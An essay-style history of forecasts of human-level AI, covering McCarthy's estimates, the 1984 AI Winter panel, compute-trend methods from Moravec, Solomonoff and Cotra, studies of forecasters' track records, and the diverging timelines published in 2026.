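McCarthy gave the best-known estimate of those years. In 1977 he told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project," he said, with the Einsteins first, and he believed it would take "five to 500 years". He had already given that range in December 1972, when he was arguing that DARPA should keep funding his laboratory. He reasoned that nobody had yet identified all the main problems, so nobody could say how long they would take to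 solve. The estimate was honest, but such a wide range gives a funder very little to plan with.

*The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984) describes a meeting with McCarthy at that year's national AI conference in Austin, Texas, where he said that things had been "slower than I'd hoped", though perhaps not slower than he had expected. He thought AI might be a difficult science like genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA. He may have originally expected faster progress than he remembered, since by Moravec's account he had founded his Stanford project to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years.

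Researchers also changed what they were trying to build. A successful expert system had one narrow job. R1, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which components a customer's computer order needed, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Someone selling such a program has to say when it will be ready, but doesn't need to predict when machines will match people. McCarthy (2004) dated this kind of AI, "an industrial technology with limited goals", to the 1970s. He doubted that much of it was on any path to human-level AI, and noted that the people doing it did not claim it was.

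The missed dates were only part of the reason. After the funding cuts of the 1970s, laboratories had to show practical results, and by the 1980s there was a lot of money in expert systems. But the histories Muehlhauser read all report that older researchers had learned to distrust their own schedules, and that some tried to pass the lesson on.

### The 1984 panel

One company's brochure at the Austin conference read, "We've built a better brain". At the same conference, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a discussion about what would happen when customers found out that nobody had built one. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of that discussion, records his worst case. Within five years, the American military's new computing programme would collapse, Japan would give up its project to build intelligent computers, the start-up companies would fail and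 nobody would fund anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said that "some" were calling this the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, so the phrase was already in use before the panel made it famous.

He did not think it very likely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA put at "nil" the chance of another cut like the one that ended the speech programme in the 1970s. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon thought disappointed customers would simply become better informed. Roger Schank of Yale was much gloomier and offered himself as an example. Ten years earlier Eugene Charniak, who had worked on children's stories at MIT, had warned him that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, and he was no longer sure that fifty would be enough.

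The researchers remembered the 1960s and predicted the collapse of the expert systems market in the second half of the 1980s, but they did not prevent it. Even before the collapse, a man in the audience from a large company said his group was trying to drop the term "AI".

However, they feared a failure of commercial promises. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow programs that would make money, and that hardly anyone was promising human-level AI soon. The bust that followed is therefore poor evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, although people often count it as the second time the field got its dates wrong.

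### Forecasting from computing trends

The few people who still gave dates wanted a firmer basis than a feeling that research was going well. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extended the trend in the price of computing to find the year when a machine that fast would be affordable. All three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in Muehlhauser's collection used some version of this method. Two were by Moravec and one was by David Waltz, an AI researcher.

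In his 1988 book, Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations a second, a tenth of the figure he later derived from the retina. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He thought human-level machines would arrive in about forty years, around 2028.

The method tolerates large mistakes. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, someone who underestimates the brain's computing power a thousandfold gets the date wrong by only ten doublings, or 15 years. That is a great advantage when estimates of that power differ by factors of thousands. It also means forecasters can agree on a date even if they disagree about the brain.

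Ray Solomonoff, who had been at the Dartmouth workshop, added the effect of machines joining the research. His forecast is not one of the three in the collection, which shows how easily a search can miss one. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost $10 million and that the price would halve every four years. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equal to all the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. From that point he used two equations:

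- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending as a share of what it would cost to double the community at the starting price. *A* is 0.173, which makes the price halve every four years if the community stays the same size. In the first equation, cheaper computing speeds up the addition of machine researchers, who make the price of computing fall faster in the second. Each effect strengthens the other, so growth is faster than exponential. If someone spends $10 million a year, *R* is 0.1 and *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years, in 2036.

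Solomonoff knew that an infinity in an equation usually means an assumption no longer holds. He still thought the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Others could check and dispute that figure, whereas Minsky had said only that such growth would be rapid.

All of this depended on somebody writing a human-level program to run on the machines. Solomonoff thought researchers first needed a general theory of problem solving. He could estimate what hardware would cost in 2025, but he could say only that the theory would take between one and 50 years, a range almost as wide as McCarthy's.

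Other trend forecasters often left that step out. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Managers can predict grind fairly well. To show how hard insight is to predict, Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone would estimate when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2012. A forecast based only on computing trends assumes that AI is all grind, and they found that forecasters seldom argued for this assumption. The distinction has since become less sharp, because Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 came partly from Claude, a program that took an enormous amount of computing to train.

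The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. He treated the falling price of computing as one example of a broader acceleration in technology and evolution, and he has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, produced the most thorough forecast based on computing power in 2020. Alexander explains her reasoning in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 magazine article. Earlier forecasters had mostly asked when someone could afford to run a program as powerful as a brain, but Cotra asked when someone could afford to train one, which takes far more computing. She estimated how much training would be needed, how fast computing would get cheaper and how fast budgets would grow. Her median date for AI that could do everything people can was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because language models had impressed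 her and partly because she had corrected some inputs, such as the price of computing, and adopted a less demanding standard for success.

Later forecasters corrected the founders' neglect of hardware by estimating the computing power required, so anyone could follow the price of chips and see whether a forecast was on course. But many of them, including Moravec, still underestimated the software, as the founders had, by assuming that the programs would soon follow once the machines were fast enough.

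In a companion study of forecasting methods, Muehlhauser cites a calculation, based on Moravec's approach, that by 2015 anyone could rent the computing power of a brain for about $3 an hour. Nobody had a human-level program to run on it. Every allowance he had seen for the difficulty of software seemed to be based on intuition. This criticism applies less to Cotra's version, because modern programs get most of their abilities from training, but she still had to guess how much training would be enough.

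### Studies of past forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala made the first systematic study of the forecasters' record. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even without those beyond 2100. Many predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 labelled as experts' and 13 of the 33 others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from anyone else's.

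That conclusion was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read their spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant. By then they had repeated the claim in a second paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), and people still quote the claim.

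The cluster doesn't depend on who counted as an expert, so the correction doesn't affect it. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) fell in the ten-year window. The usual explanation is that a date about twenty years off is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. That may be true of some forecasters, but someone who honestly believed that AI was a few decades away would pick the same dates. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

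Their more general reason for distrusting experts doesn't depend on the spreadsheet either. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but someone forecasting human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. The 2014 paper gives the example of the Dartmouth proposal, which by any reasonable test at the time should have been more reliable than Dreyfus's criticism. Its authors included some of the people who knew most about computers, and they had divided the problem sensibly. Dreyfus had no training in the field, yet he was closer to the truth about the following decades.

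Muehlhauser objects to the sample. He took 65 forecasts made by individuals, from a later version of the same collection, and grouped them by source. Five came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Together, these make up 71% of the total. The people who searched for the forecasts worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had close ties to the second and third groups, and they might have found quite different forecasts if they had known more people in machine learning. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the list.

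### Should the old failures count against short forecasts now?

Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone and had working programs, yet their predictions were wrong by decades. Many people conclude that when today's experts say human-level AI is a few years away, their dates are probably too early as well. Armstrong and Sotala gave this argument some support. By 2012 the dates of 15 predictions in their list had passed, and those 15 had been made just as far ahead of their target dates as the newer ones were.

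All 15 failed forecasts were too early, but no forecast can prove too late until human-level AI exists. Someone could have drawn up a similar list of failures for powered flight in 1902. The sample of early forecasts is also tiny and comes from the same few people. The researchers polled in 1972 were much less optimistic, with a median date of 2022.

Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance of success from the record of failure alone. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Seventy years after Dartmouth, that gives human-level AI about a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten, which is low but too high to ignore. The rule is very crude, since in 1957, after one year without success, it would have given 83% for the next ten. Forecasters who have evidence about the machines themselves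 should rely mostly on that.

Since 2016 forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and predicted milestones too late. That year Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. When Alexander checked the answers in 2023, he judged that their median dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six. In 2022 Grace asked a new group of researchers the same questions. Nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

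The score of nine to none makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and so no median forecast could have proved too early by 2023. Some of the nine milestones had also been reached before the survey, so some of the errors came from not knowing about recent results rather than from poor prediction. But eight of the nine were reached before the date by which the researchers had given them even a 10% chance. If the researchers had judged their uncertainty well, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have come that early.

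The largest miss came later and concerned when a machine would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. The median forecast was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. An OpenAI model reached this milestone in May 2026, when it disproved Erdős's conjecture, so the forecasts were 40 and 11 years too late. The 2016 group had also expected machines to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but neither had happened when Alexander wrote.

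Other forecasts of long timelines have held up so far. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page, records a 2016 poll by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni of 80 fellows of the main American AI society. None expected superintelligence within ten years, and a quarter said it would never come. Ten years later, machines surpass people in some fields, such as mathematics, but not in intellect as a whole.

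Forecasting tournaments offer a larger sample of short-range questions, and their forecasters did not generally expect progress too late or too early. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions with known answers from a forecasting website. The forecasters underestimated how well programs would score on standard tests, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts were only a little better than assigning equal probability to every possible answer. Most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared.

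In his 2026 essay *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews argues for taking short forecasts seriously. As a journalist in 2015, he had dismissed a small community that expected AI to transform the world, partly because large institutions seemed unworried. He now thinks those institutions were bad at prediction. He points to two forecasters from that community, Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Another, Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, but it was on track to reach $650–700 billion.

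Matthews picked these people after seeing they had been right, and forecasting next year's revenue is much easier than forecasting human-level AI. He admits that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, sometimes went badly wrong. Still, anyone who discounted short forecasts because of Simon and Minsky would have done badly over the past ten years. Alexander's advice seems better. He warns that people use uncertainty as an excuse to move the date in the direction they already preferred, when a poor record is a reason to allow for larger errors in both directions.

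### Forecasts in late 2026

The forecasts of 2026 are further apart than ever. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November. All the forecasters in the update think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In June the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It reports when a panel expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions.

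| Who | What they forecast | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A chess champion and three other feats | by 1967 | A handful of programs and the speed of research |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few areas of intellect beyond machines | within a generation | Programs that played games, did mathematics and handled some English |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level machines | about 2028 | The price of computing and an estimate of the brain |
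| Cotra, 2020 | AI that can do everything people can | 2052 (median) | The cost of training |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than leading professionals in all non-physical work | 2050 (median) | Each panellist's judgement |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | probably 2027 | An estimate of how much AI already speeds up one company's research |

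The forecasts in the last two rows differ partly because they concern different milestones. AI could take over AI research years before it could do every office job, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the panel's milestone. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results. Even so, the two groups clearly disagree. If the AI Futures Project is right about when AI will be able to do virtually every task, the panel's median is about twenty years too late.

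Forecasters now have much better evidence than Simon had in 1957. Simon had a few programs, each of which did one thing, and no measurements of how they had improved. Forecasters today have years of test scores and records of computing power for hundreds of models, and a single model can attempt nearly any intellectual task. The evidence about self-improvement has changed the most. Minsky could only argue that it would be rapid once it began, and could not say how close it was, whereas the AI Futures Project starts from an estimate of a speed-up that is already happening.

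That estimate covers one company, and today's speed-up may not keep growing. If computing power for experiments matters nearly as much as researchers' labour, as some models of AI research assume, a laboratory with unlimited machine researchers would still be limited by its chips. In the 1950s, the founders generalised from logic and chess, where a machine can check whether it has succeeded. The most spectacular results of 2026 are in mathematics, where a machine can also check its success, but much professional work has no such test.

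Today's forecasters state their claims more carefully. Simon predicted ten years without giving a probability, while the AI Futures Project gives probabilities, names the condition that would change them and revises them in public. The revisions can be large. Before November, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI would replace the best AI researchers before 2029.
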